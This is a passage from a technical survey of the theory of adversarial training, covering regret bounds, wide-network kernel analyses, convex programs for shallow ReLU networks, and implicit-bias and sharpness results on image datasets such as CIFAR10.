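The earlier run on φ(θ) = |θ₁| + 2|θ₂| shows that the bound can hold even when some steps raise the loss. That run started at distance 1 from the minimiser and took ten steps with ‖v‖² = 5 and η = 0.1, so the bound is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Every second step raised φ, but the robust losses before each of the ten steps still average exactly 0.75. The bound is exact here because g is linear in θ and the run ends at the minimiser.

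### A weak attack also satisfies the bound

Step 5 works for any attack because it evaluates the attack's shifts at u, where the loss they produce is at most the robust loss. At θ_t, the bound covers only the shifts the attack found. If the attack always returns δ = 0, for example, G_t is the clean loss, and the bound guarantees only that ordinary training reaches a clean loss not much higher than the best robust loss nearby. The bound also allows the surrogate loss to fall while the robust loss rises, as happened in the cubic example of the previous section.

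If the attack's error is at most κ at every step, the average true robust loss is at most Φ(u) + RL/√T + ξ + κ. Convergence can therefore be proved without solving the hard inner problem, but a claim of true robustness depends on how closely the attack solves it. Gao and colleagues list this among their limitations and ask whether the guarantee could extend to attacks other than the one used in training.

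Their theorem also bounds only the lowest surrogate loss during the run, so a single iteration at which the attack happens to fail could satisfy it. A bound on the average loss is harder to satisfy. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) states its regret theorem for the average, although its final result also concerns the best iterate.

### Is there a robust network near the start?

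The regret bound is useful only if Φ(u) is small, which requires a robust network within distance R of the random initial weights. Gao and colleagues look for one among the functions that an infinitely wide linearised network can represent. They assume that one of these functions is close to the correct label throughout the perturbation set of every training example. This assumption holds if the network's kernel can approximate any continuous function and the perturbation sets of differently labelled examples do not touch.

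A network of finite width has only a random sample of the hidden units in an infinitely wide one. If the sample is large enough, the network can approximate the robust function with small changes to its weights. For a target robust loss τ, the required width grows like R⁴/τ², where R now depends on the data, the perturbation set and τ.

This R can be very large. For the activation max(0, z)², the proof gives a width of order (1/τ)^(d+1), ignoring constants and logarithms. Reaching a robust loss of 0.1 on CIFAR10, where d is 3,072, would take about 10^3073 units. Gao and colleagues describe their existence results as only qualitative guidance.

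Zhang and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on d by constructing the robust function explicitly. Suppose that all training inputs have length 1, that any two are at least s apart, and that the adversary can move an input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, with ε below s/2. For vectors of length 1,

xᵢ·x = 1 − ‖x − xᵢ‖²/2.

A shifted copy of xᵢ therefore has an inner product with xᵢ of at least 1 − ε²/2, while a shifted copy of any other example has one of at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2. The gap between these values is γ/2, where γ = s(s − 2ε). Now choose a polynomial q that is close to 1 above the gap and close to 0 below it. The function

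f*(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x)

is then close to yᵢ at every allowed shift of xᵢ.

A polynomial needs a high degree to change quickly from 0 to 1. Here a degree of (24/γ) ln(48n/τ) is enough. Zhang and colleagues then prove that a two-layer ReLU network whose width is polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ) can approximate f* with weights close to their initial values.

For this width to be polynomial in n and 1/τ as well, γ must stay above a fixed constant. Random inputs in high dimension are about 1.22 apart in this setting, which gives γ = 1.38 for ε = 0.05. If the closest pair were only 0.3 apart, γ would be 0.06, and the exponent 1/γ would rise from 0.7 to 17. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each of 500 CIFAR10 images to its nearest neighbour in the training set and judge that all but a very small fraction are well separated. One could remove the exceptions and count them as errors.

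The table compares the results, leaving out constants and logarithms. H is the number of trained layers. The papers scale their weights differently, so R does not mean exactly the same thing in each column.

| | Gao and colleagues, deep | Gao and colleagues, two layers | Zhang and colleagues, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU | Smooth | ReLU |
| Projection onto the ball | Yes | No | No |
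| Width to come within τ of the best robust loss nearby | The larger of R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and d² | R⁴/τ² | Polynomial in d, n, R and 1/τ |
| Training steps | R²H²/τ² | √m/τ | R²/τ² |
| Width to bring the surrogate loss itself below τ | No explicit bound | (1/τ)^(d+1), for max(0, z)² | Polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ) |

For two-layer networks, the number of steps in Gao and colleagues' theorem grows with √m, so an exponential width also means exponentially many steps. In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the number of steps does not depend on d, and R is polynomial in (n/τ)^(1/γ).

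Even the polynomial widths are far larger than those used in practice. The deep theorem with R = 1, H = 5 and τ = 0.1 gives about 10^18 units per layer if we set its unknown constant to 1. The proof by Zhang and colleagues requires m to be at least of order n⁸, which is about 4 × 10^37 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10. Adding layers does not help, since the bound of Gao and colleagues grows with H. They concede that their analysis uses no structure of the network beyond its width.

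Robust training needs some extra capacity, though nobody has shown that it needs widths of this size. Gao and colleagues measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. A network can fit any n points with order n parameters and a VC dimension of at most order n log n. A family that can fit every well-separated set of n points, while keeping the label constant within a fixed distance of each point, has a VC dimension of at least order nd.

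The proof places d points close together in each of n/2 clusters. For any labelling, one ball can cover a cluster's positive points and a separate ball can cover its negative ones. A family that can label all these balls correctly can therefore label all nd/2 points arbitrarily. This is a worst case over positions and labels, and real images may need much less capacity.

### What the adversary changes in the infinite-width limit

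The regret bound applies only to the training loss, not to performance on unseen images. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) uses the linear regime to study robust overfitting, the decline in robustness on unseen images as training continues.

The analysis covers fully connected networks of any depth with smooth activations. To make the attack easier to handle, it replaces the fixed ball S with gradient ascent in continuous time, which starts at the clean input and runs for a limited time at a chosen rate. As the widths go to infinity, the robustly trained network approaches a linearised network, whose behaviour under squared loss has an explicit formula.

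The idea is easiest to see for a single output and an attack of constant strength. Let r be the vector of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ on the clean training inputs, and K the matrix of kernel values between these inputs.

1. In ordinary training with very small steps, the errors obey dr/dt = −Kr.
2. In the linearised model, the attack multiplies the error on example i by a factor cᵢ above 1, which depends on the attack's strength and on the input gradient at xᵢ.
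3. Let E be the diagonal matrix of these factors. Robust training then obeys dr/dt = −KEr.

The adversary therefore changes only how fast each example influences training. If K is positive definite, all errors still tend to zero. Because r shrinks at the rate KEr, the total contribution of the examples over the whole run, the integral of Er, equals K⁻¹r(0). This does not depend on E, so the final network is the one that ordinary training would have produced. Fu and Wang call this effect adversarial training (AT) degeneration. They extend the result, under further conditions, to attacks whose strength varies during training, and propose the effect as the main cause of robust overfitting. On this account, stopping early would help because the factors cᵢ still influence the network at that point.

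The formula also shows how a network can satisfy the regret bound without being robust. Once the error at a clean input is zero, the squared loss has zero gradient there, so an attack that starts at that input cannot move. If this happens at every training input, the surrogate loss is zero on the whole training set, even if the network makes large errors at nearby inputs. PGD with random starts is less likely to get stuck this way, which is one reason to doubt that the same mechanism operates in ordinary robust training.

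The limit also weakens the attack, because it sends the input dimension d to infinity along with the widths while the attack moves each input by only a bounded Euclidean distance. An l-infinity ball with fixed ε has a Euclidean radius of ε√d, which grows without bound as d increases. The approximation theorem holds for any fixed training time as the width grows, but degeneration appears only after a long time, and a finite network might leave the linear regime before then.

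Fu and Wang optimised the example weights of an infinite-width network directly, using PGD attacks on held-out images. They used 12,000 CIFAR10 images and compared the resulting network with one of infinite width trained without an adversary and with finite networks trained robustly. The table gives accuracy in per cent under PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Finite width, robust training | Infinite width, no adversary | Infinite width, optimised weights |
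|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| 5 convolutional layers | 11.1 | 1.7 | 23.5 |

Changing only the weights of the examples thus made the infinite-width predictor far more robust. This is consistent with the idea that a network stopped early can be robust even if its long-run limit is not. But the weights came from attacks on held-out images rather than from robust training, so the experiment does not test whether degeneration causes robust overfitting in finite networks. The convolutional comparison is also weak, because the finite networks scored little better than random guessing among ten classes.

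### Trained networks leave the initial linear regime

As Fu and Wang note, a 2022 theorem shows that two-layer networks near their initialisation are vulnerable to attack when the output weights are fixed and the inputs lie on the unit sphere. This is a theoretical reason to want a network to move far from its initial weights. The theorem need not contradict the existence results above, which allow R to grow with the number of examples and the required accuracy.

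Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured how far practical networks depart from a constant kernel. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with PGD and computed the kernel on 500 images after every epoch. They defined the distance between two kernels as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, treating each matrix as a long vector. The kernel changed quickly at first, but the distance from one epoch to the next stayed close to zero between epochs 10 and 100, before the first cut in the learning rate. Ordinary training and the other forms of robust training they tested showed the same pattern.

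The kernel changes early in training, so the theorems, which keep the initial kernel fixed, do not describe these runs from their random start. According to Li and colleagues, Loo and colleagues found in earlier measurements that robust training reaches its new kernel much faster than ordinary training does, and that this kernel itself provides some of the robustness.

The regret argument could still apply later in training. It requires the loss to be nearly convex only in a region that contains the remaining iterates and a good solution u, and that region need not be centred on a random initialisation. If the network became nearly linear after epoch 10, the argument could start there.

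The kernel measurements do not establish this. A distance of 0.001 per epoch corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees, and 35 such changes in the same direction would turn the kernel by 90 degrees. A stable kernel on 500 images also does not imply near-linearity at every shift the adversary could choose. A direct test would use the perturbations found during training to compare the loss at later parameters with the tangent inequality at an earlier epoch.

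## Linear and shallow models that can be analysed exactly

The theorems for very wide networks require the output to stay almost linear in the weights, and they do not show how close the attack comes to the true maximum. Simpler models allow stronger conclusions. For a network with one hidden layer, a change of variables can make robust training convex, or an assumption about the data can replace the assumptions of convexity and large width. For linear models, the theory can also predict which solution training approaches and how fast.

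### A convex program for two-layer ReLU networks

In the first section, replacing the product w₁w₂ with a single weight made the loss convex. In 2020 Pilanci and Ergen extended this idea to networks of the form f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ max(0, uⱼ·x), trained with a convex loss and the penalty (λ/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²). *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on their result. The conversion to a convex problem has five steps.

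1. Record each hidden unit's activation pattern, which lists the training inputs on which the unit is active. While the pattern stays fixed, the unit's output is linear in u.
2. Replace the unit's weights by the vector v = |α|u. At an active input x, the unit then contributes v·x or −v·x to the output, depending on the sign of α.
3. Rescale u and α in opposite directions, which leaves v unchanged, until the penalty is as small as possible. It then equals λ‖v‖.
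4. Merge any two units that share a pattern and a sign by adding their vectors. The output stays the same and the penalty does not increase.
5. Assign one vector per sign to every possible pattern. Linear inequalities ensure that the vector produces its pattern, with v·x ≥ 0 on the active inputs and v·x ≤ 0 on the others.

The result is a convex minimisation problem with linear constraints. Its minimum equals the lowest loss the original network can reach if the network has enough hidden units, and n + 1 units are always enough for n training inputs.

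The first section also gave the example of a network that computes |x|. With training inputs 1 and −1, a unit with a positive incoming weight is active only on the first input, and a unit with a negative one only on the second. If both output weights are positive, the outputs are v₁ and −v₂, where v₁ ≥ 0 and v₂ ≤ 0. The squared error for the target 1 is then (1 − v₁)² + (1 + v₂)². Exchanging the two units previously gave a second, distant solution, but both orderings now correspond to the single point v₁ = 1, v₂ = −1.

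### How many patterns are there?

Each training input x defines a hyperplane of weight vectors u with u·x = 0. The n hyperplanes cut the weight space into regions, and each region has its own pattern. In two dimensions, n lines through the origin produce at most 2n regions. For data of rank r (the number of independent directions in the inputs), the number of patterns is at most

min{2ⁿ, 2r(e(n − 1)/r)^r}.

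With 1,000 inputs of rank 10, this bound is about 4 × 10²⁵. The table gives the computation needed for one iteration or pass with squared error and no adversary, omitting constants. The third column uses n = 1,000 and d = r = 10, where d is the input dimension. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits the program into smaller problems with simple solutions.

| Method | Cost | Example | Guarantee |
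|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point solver, all patterns | d³r³(n/r)^(3r) | 10⁶⁶ | Global minimum |
| ADMM, all patterns | d²r²(n/r)^(2r) | 10⁴⁴ | Global minimum |
| ADMM, sampled patterns | n²d² | 10⁸ | Minimum of the sampled program |
| Stochastic gradient descent on the network | n²d | 10⁷ | None in general |

To sample patterns, one draws random weight vectors and keeps only the patterns they produce. Bai and colleagues prove that a sample whose size grows linearly with n is enough to bound, with high probability, the chance that one more random pattern would lower the minimum. For n = 1,000 and about 20,000 sampled patterns, this chance is at most 10% with probability at least 90%.

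Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not bound the distance to the exact minimum, but they argue that the gap should be small because adding further patterns rarely helps. However, a pattern that occupies a tiny region of weight space will almost never appear in a sample, even if it would greatly lower the loss. Their experiments still produced good classifiers with far fewer patterns than training examples.

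### Adding the worst-case perturbation

An adversary can move an input across a unit's threshold, and the unit's output is then no longer linear in v. Bai and colleagues prevent this by strengthening the constraints. For an l-infinity ball, a shift can change v·x by at most ε‖v‖₁, so they require

v·x ≥ ε‖v‖₁ on active inputs and v·x ≤ −ε‖v‖₁ on the others.

The list of patterns must also include those that arise only at shifted inputs.

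No unit now switches on or off inside any perturbation set, so the output at a shifted training input x + δ is s·(x + δ), where s is the signed sum of the active units' vectors. With the logistic loss, the inner maximum has the same closed form as in logistic regression with weight vector s, and it is convex in the vectors v.

The convex program therefore calculates the exact robust training loss of every network it allows, which a PGD attack cannot do. However, it excludes some networks, so its minimum is only an upper bound on the lowest robust loss. For example, if the input has one coordinate and the adversary cannot change the biases, each unit's kink must lie at least ε from every training input. If neighbouring inputs are always less than 2ε apart, no kink fits between them, and the network must be a straight line over the whole range of the data.

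This approach restores convexity in the parameters, one of the four conditions in the first section. It also restores differentiability, another of the four, if the loss is a smooth function of the output. As in logistic regression, the maximum of the inner problem has a formula even though the problem is not concave in δ. More than one δ can still attain the maximum, but a convex solver can handle such ties.

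In a deeper network, the second hidden layer receives inputs that depend on trained weights, so the data alone no longer determine its activation patterns. Bai and colleagues cite convex programs for deeper networks without an adversary and outline possible extensions of their own method. Requiring that no unit in any layer switch on or off within a perturbation set would also exclude more networks.

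### Improving a network that is already trained

In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) take the patterns from a trained network instead of sampling them. They also replace the inner maximum with a penalty on the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of Euclidean distance in the input. With squared error, an input shift of length ε can raise the loss to at most (|f(x) − y| + Lε)², so a small L limits the increase.

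Computing the Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, but a semidefinite program, a convex problem with matrix constraints, gives an upper bound on it. Adding this bound to the training loss makes the training problem non-convex. Yin and Lesage-Landry make it convex by fixing the output weights, the activation patterns and the auxiliary variables of the Lipschitz bound. They then alternate between finding the best hidden weights and updating the auxiliary variables. The starting network always satisfies the constraints, so the objective never rises, but it may settle above the global minimum because the activation patterns stay fixed.

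The experiments tested networks with 100 hidden units on four small regression datasets and one synthetic function, with ten trials each. The table shows the average percentage by which the convex program lowered the training objective. The starting networks came from gradient descent for the weight-decay columns and from an existing ADMM method for the Lipschitz columns. Negative numbers mean the objective rose.

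| Dataset | Weight decay, all patterns | Weight decay, half the patterns | Lipschitz penalty, all patterns | Lipschitz penalty, half the patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 23.7 | 14.0 | 5.9 | −27.2 |
| Machine | 9.7 | 5.6 | 7.5 | −10.3 |
| Solar | 3.8 | −3.2 | 3.7 | −4.0 |
| Rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.9 | −13.1 | 3.9 | −109.5 |
| Wine | 1.6 | −75.6 | 5.6 | −101.8 |

The gains with all patterns follow from the theorem. The losses with half the patterns show how much can be lost by sampling, although 50 patterns are fewer than Bai and colleagues' result would require.

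A lower objective does not guarantee better robustness on unseen data. Yin and Lesage-Landry measured this robustness with PGD attacks of size 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their network alone had the lowest median error at all three sizes in eight combinations of dataset and starting method, but not in the others, so the benefit depends on the dataset. They leave deeper networks to future work.

### Leaky ReLU networks of any width

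Convex programs avoid gradient descent on the original weights. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) analyses ordinary robust training, including the PGD attack, for a two-layer network of any width.

The hidden units use the leaky ReLU max(αz, z), which has slope α > 0 for negative inputs. The output weights stay fixed at κ or −κ, and training changes only the hidden weights W. The analysis makes the strong assumption that every input has length at most R and that some unit vector v⋆ satisfies y v⋆·x ≥ γ for every example, so a linear classifier separates the classes with margin γ. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that such data do not require a nonlinear network. The adversary may shift inputs by a Euclidean distance ε smaller than γ.

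They change only the loss that the attack maximises. Let z = y f(x + δ), which is positive when the network classifies the input correctly. Training still uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)), but the attack maximises the reflected loss −log(1 + e^z). Both losses fall as z rises, so they have the same maximisers, but their slopes differ. At z = 5, where the network is confident and correct, the slope is −0.007 for the logistic loss and −0.993 for the reflected loss. An attack on the logistic loss can therefore stall at a confident prediction, as happened with the overconfident text classifiers described earlier.

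A standard network trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart had an error rate of 0.3% under a Euclidean PGD attack and 25.6% under the reflected version. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient gave identical results with both losses, because reflection does not change the sign. On CIFAR10, reflecting the loss towards the most likely wrong class made little difference. Networks trained with 16 attack steps and ε = 8/255 reached 48.9% robust accuracy without reflection and 48.8% with it.

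### Why the attack becomes tractable

The reflected loss is concave in z, but the network is still nonlinear in δ. The proof therefore tracks the distance to a successful attack, as proofs in convex optimisation track the distance to a minimiser. Let x′ be the current attacked input and x⋆ an allowed input on which the network is clearly wrong.

1. The network has no biases and leaky ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so f(x′) = ∇ₓf(x′)·x′.
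2. The product ∇ₓf(x′)·x⋆ is the output at x⋆ of a linear model in which every hidden unit keeps the slope it has at x′.
3. This linear model is wrong about a unit with weights w only if w·x′ and w·x⋆ have opposite signs. Then |w·x⋆| is at most ‖w‖ times the distance between x′ and x⋆, so the error is small.
4. If f is wrong at x⋆ by a large enough amount, the linear model is wrong there too. Concavity then implies that gradient ascent cannot stay at inputs with much lower reflected loss.

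"Large enough" means that, with W scaled to length 1, the output has the wrong sign and a size of at least ρ = 2ε(1 − α)κ√m. (The printed proof bounds the distance between two points in a ball of radius ε by ε, but it can be 2ε, so the constant should be 4 rather than 2.) When such a shift exists, the attack theorem bounds the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label at x⋆. This probability is at most twice its value at the PGD attack, plus 4ε²/(ηT) after T attack steps of size η. Since the probability at x⋆ is at least one half, a long enough attack finds a shift where it is close to one quarter or higher. This is weaker than finding a true maximiser, but it is enough to bound the error rate.

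### From training steps to robust error

The outer proof needs neither convexity nor a good attack. For any allowed shift δ, y v⋆·(x + δ) is at least γ − ε. Every hidden unit has a slope of at least α, so each update to W has a component along one fixed direction built from v⋆, and the size of this component is at least proportional to the probability of the wrong label at the attacked input. Since the length of W grows no faster than √T, the average probability of the wrong label must fall at least as fast as 1/√T. This argument fails for ordinary ReLU because α is zero and inactive units contribute nothing.

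Combining the two parts bounds the robust error on unseen data. The number of training steps needed to bring it to at most 2τ is of order

(R + ε)² / ((γ − ε)²α²τ²),

and each step needs an attack of 8ε²/(ητ) iterations. The expected error of at least one network in the run then meets the bound. With R = 1, γ = 0.2, ε = 0.1, α = 0.5 and τ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 12 million training steps, each on a fresh example. The attack's step size must shrink as the weights grow, so later attacks can take longer.

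The bound counts an example as an error only if some shift pushes the scaled output below −ρ. In the example above, with κ = 1/√m, ρ is 0.1 and the output never exceeds 1.1 in absolute value. Mianjy and Arora extend the result to any positive ρ by choosing smaller output weights, but this shrinks all outputs by the same factor, so for given hidden weights the same attacks count as before. The threshold ρ is zero only in the linear case, α = 1, where the theorem covers every successful attack.

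Most of the four conditions still do not hold here. The steps above replace concavity in δ with a weaker inequality that points towards one successful attack, and the separating direction v⋆ takes the place of convexity in θ. The proof requires neither a unique maximiser nor a differentiable network, but it does rely on whether each hidden unit raises or lowers the output. In a deeper network this can depend on the input and change during training, so the same argument no longer provides a fixed direction in which every update makes progress.

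### Which linear classifier does robust training find?

For linear models, the same kind of argument can identify the limit of training. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) studies a classifier θ·x with the exponential loss exp(−y θ·x). If the perturbation radius ε is smaller than the largest margin achievable by a linear classifier, measured in the adversary's norm, the robust loss can approach zero but never reach it. The weights grow without limit, and only their direction matters. Although the loss is convex, the standard distance argument does not apply because there is no minimiser to measure distance from. If ε exceeds the largest margin, the robust loss has a unique finite minimiser.

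For Euclidean shifts, the direction of θ approaches the one with the largest Euclidean margin, as it does under ordinary gradient descent. For other norms, the limit depends on ε and is the vector of unit Euclidean length that maximises the smallest value of y θ·(x + δ) over all examples and allowed shifts.

Suppose the adversary can shift two examples, (2, 1) with label +1 and (−2, −1) with label −1, by up to ε in the l-infinity norm. The limit then maximises 2θ₁ + θ₂ − ε‖θ‖₁.

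| ε | Limiting direction | Shift needed to reach the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | (3, 1) | 1.75 |
| From 1 to just below 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |

The adversary makes training rely less on the weaker feature, and once ε reaches 1 the classifier gives it no weight. In general, the limit of training approaches the classifier with the largest margin in the adversary's norm as ε rises towards that margin. Li and colleagues prove convergence at a rate of only log n/log t after t steps, so in practice training may stop far from the limit.

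Euclidean robust training can be much faster than ordinary training. Consider a single feature with margin 1 and very small steps. The weight then obeys

dθ/dt = (1 − ε) exp(−(1 − ε)θ), so θ = log(1 + (1 − ε)²t)/(1 − ε).

At t = 10,000, θ is 9.2 without an adversary and 65 with ε = 0.95. The adversary keeps the loss high, so the gradient stays large and the weight keeps growing. In higher dimensions, the part of θ that points away from the limit stays bounded, so faster growth also makes the direction converge faster. Li and colleagues choose ε just below the margin and obtain a directional error of about 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/log T for ordinary training. This choice requires knowing the margin in advance.

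For the linear model, φ is convex and the maximiser has a closed form. With Euclidean shifts, the maximiser is unique except at θ = 0, where every shift is a maximiser and φ has a kink. Training starts at this point, but after the first step the weights stay at least a fixed distance from it, so the kink does not affect later steps. The proof assumes small learning rates, and the next section considers large ones.

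Li and colleagues point out that, for deep nonlinear networks, the perturbation no longer acts as a simple norm penalty and researchers lack a suitable definition of the margin. In their tests on the digits 2 and 9, networks with one hidden layer also fitted clean images faster under robust training, but the theory does not explain this.

### Exact learning curves in high dimensions

The previous result describes where training ends, while *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) predicts the whole learning curve for models whose output depends on the input only through θ·x. The data come from a mixture of two Gaussian distributions, and each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a new example. A Euclidean shift of length at most ε can change θ·x by any amount up to ε‖θ‖, so the inner problem reduces to choosing one number.

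In least squares with zero-mean Gaussian inputs, the worst shift adds ε‖θ‖ to the size of each error. If s is the root mean squared error on clean inputs, the average robust loss is therefore

Φ(θ) = s²/2 + ε√(2/π) s‖θ‖ + ε²‖θ‖²/2.

Sabelli proves that, as the input dimension d grows, random fluctuations average out and the robust loss and the distance to its minimiser follow a deterministic system of differential equations. With very high probability, the deviation from the solution of these equations shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

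The gradient of Φ explains what the adversary does. Let r = ‖θ‖/s. Robust training then behaves like ridge regression, which is least squares with the penalty λ‖θ‖²/2, except that both the learning rate and λ change during training. The adversary multiplies the learning rate by 1 + ε√(2/π) r, and the penalty is

λ = (ε² + ε√(2/π)/r) / (1 + ε√(2/π) r).

For ε = 0.5, as r increases from 0.1 to 1 to 10, λ falls from 4.1 to 0.46 to 0.06 and the learning-rate factor rises from 1.04 to 1.40 to 4.99. The adversary therefore acts mainly as a penalty while the errors are large compared with the weights, and mainly speeds up learning once the fit is good.

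If r converges, the weights converge to the ridge solution for the final λ. Along an axis where the inputs have variance k, training recovers a fraction k/(k + λ) of the true weight. With λ = 0.46, that fraction is 68% for k = 1 but only 18% for k = 0.1.

The equations also show that no constant learning rate reduces the distance to the robust minimiser throughout training. In noise-free least squares without an adversary, a small enough constant rate does this, because every example's gradient is zero at the solution. With an adversary, the individual gradients remain non-zero even where their average is zero, so the largest rate that reduces the distance falls to zero. Sabelli derives the best schedules for lowering the distance and the robust loss, but both require information unavailable in practice.

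Φ is strongly convex for every positive ε, and the maximiser is unique unless θ is zero or the model fits an example exactly. The second exception can occur at the minimiser of Φ. With noise-free targets and inputs of unit variance in every direction, the minimiser is the true weight vector whenever ε is below √(2/π), about 0.80. With these weights the model fits every example exactly, so each example has two maximisers, which are opposite shifts. Φ is not differentiable there, and Sabelli's theorem covers training only while Φ stays differentiable, so it applies as training approaches this minimiser but not once it gets there.

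With even one hidden layer, the shift would affect the output through a separate product w·δ for each hidden unit, and the worst case would no longer reduce to a single number.

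## What is measured when deep networks are trained robustly

No formula gives the robust loss φ of a deep network, so experiments record the surrogate robust loss instead. Even a decrease in φ would not show how many images an adversary can make the network misclassify. Several of the measured effects also appear in models whose robust loss is convex, so non-convexity cannot be their cause in those models.

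### Loss curves and what they average over

The steadily falling loss curves reported by Mądry and colleagues show only the trend over a whole training run. Testing whether a single update lowered φ would require attacking the same images as strongly as possible before and after that update.

The curves are also computed with the training attack, so they would fall even if the network learned to resist only that attack. Cevher, Alexander Robey, Fabian Latorre and their co-authors showed how this failure can develop as training continues. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with the fast gradient sign method and compared the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, with the last one. Accuracy under the training attack was 94% at both checkpoints, but accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 42.6% at the best to 1.5% at the last. At the last checkpoint, accuracy on clean images was 75.4%, lower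 than under the training attack, so the network must have been inferring the label from the perturbation itself.

Sometimes training fails to reduce even the surrogate loss. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, although they learned accurate classifiers when trained without an adversary.

### Large steps on a convex robust loss

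Feng and Paudice studied full-batch gradient descent with a constant learning rate of any size. Their theorems are about robust logistic regression, where φ is convex and a formula gives the worst perturbation, so non-convexity and weak attacks cannot affect the result.

If a linear classifier can separate the classes under every allowed shift, the weights approach the limiting direction described in the previous section, whatever the step size. The earlier result of Li and colleagues required step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. After t steps, the directional error is of order ln ln t / ln t, and a dataset of two examples shows that this convergence rate cannot be improved. On that dataset, the leading term of the error after a million steps is 0.19, or about 11 degrees.

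The robust loss also tends to zero on every such dataset, at a rate of about 1/t. Wu and colleagues had proved that the loss in ordinary logistic regression falls at every step after some point, but Feng and Paudice construct datasets on which the robust loss rises infinitely often, for every constant learning rate.

The construction uses one example with a strong feature of size 2 and many features much weaker than ε. The best weight for each weak feature is zero, but gradient steps overshoot and leave all these weights slightly positive or negative. Each nonzero weight adds to the penalty ε‖w‖₁. With 100 weak features of size 0.1, ε = 1 and a learning rate of 1, the robust loss starts at 0.69 when w = 0 and is 88.6 after two updates, 69.9 after nine and 0.0006 after ten.

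As the fit improves, the updates to all weights shrink by a common factor. The harm from the weak weights therefore stays in proportion to the gain from the strong one, and the increases never stop. However, the proof shows that the ratio between successive gradient factors tends to 1, so each late increase is small even relative to the current loss.

Feng and Paudice stress that the increases also occur between points where φ is differentiable, so a bad choice of subgradient at a kink does not explain them. In the proof, the weak weights go from positive to negative and back, and the loss ends higher than it began. Every outer step from these points follows a descent direction. The kink still matters because each step jumps across it, as in the earlier example that started at (1, 0.01).

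The theorem also rules out a single convergence rate for all datasets. For any ε below 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, there is a dataset on which no constant learning rate brings the loss at step T below a positive constant that depends only on ε. This result has little direct bearing on images, because the construction needs 16T⁴ weak features, which is more than 16 million for any permitted T, and a CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values.

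### Sharpness below the usual threshold

In the same paper, Feng and Paudice also measure the sharpness of neural networks, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss in θ. On a quadratic with curvature k, a gradient step with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηk, so the iterates move away from the minimum if k exceeds 2/η. When researchers train ordinary networks with full-batch gradient descent, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then oscillates around it, a behaviour known as the edge of stability.

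The experiments used 1,000 CIFAR10 images from four classes, squared error and no random batches. The four architectures were:

- a fully connected network (MLP) with two hidden layers of 256 units;
- a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers;
- a residual network (ResNet) with nine blocks;
- a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The networks had between 293,000 and 854,000 parameters. The main attack was the fast gradient sign method with radii of 2/255 to 4/255, and the researchers repeated the runs with PGD and with Euclidean perturbations.

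Without an adversary, sharpness behaved as expected in every case except the MLP at the smallest learning rate. With an adversary, sharpness also rose at first, but then oscillated with a downward trend and ended well below 2/η. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and with 600 or 800 training images. Random input perturbations, redrawn at every iteration, did not reproduce it in the CNN, so a changing loss function alone does not explain the decline.

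The adversarial loss started to oscillate at about the same time as the sharpness did, though it kept falling over longer periods. These runs used every image at every step, so the oscillation cannot come from batch noise, one of the two explanations considered earlier for uneven loss curves. The adversary is not necessarily the cause either, because ordinary training also oscillates at the edge of stability.

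These measurements hold the perturbations fixed, so they miss how the worst-case perturbation changes with the parameters. In the example θδ, where the robust loss φ is |θ|, the loss at any fixed δ is linear in θ, so the measured sharpness would be zero everywhere even though φ has a kink at θ = 0. Low measured sharpness is therefore not evidence that φ is smooth.

A two-parameter model suggests why the sharpness falls. Let the network compute b(a + z) for an input z, and train it to return 0 at z = 0 with the Huber loss. Without an adversary, every point with a = 0 or b = 0 is a minimum, and large-step training ends at a = 0 with a sharpness of b², close to 2/η. But b is also the slope of the output with respect to the input, so an adversary who can shift z can raise the loss wherever b ≠ 0. The only robust minima have b = 0, and Feng and Paudice prove that, for small learning rates and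 under mild conditions, training then ends with a sharpness of order η + ε². This effect does involve non-convexity, since it depends on a product of parameters and on which of many minima training reaches.

### Scattered gradients as ε grows

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, examined how the size of the perturbation set affects training. Suppose the parameter gradient of g changes by at most β per unit of θ and b per unit of δ. They show that the gradients of φ at two parameter vectors then differ by at most

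β‖θ − θ′‖ + 2εb.

The second term does not shrink as θ′ approaches θ, so the gradient may jump by up to 2εb. Such gradients are called scattered. The gradient of the convex function ε|θ|, which is the maximum of θδ over |δ| ≤ ε, attains this bound by jumping from −ε to ε at θ = 0. A convex function can therefore have scattered gradients.

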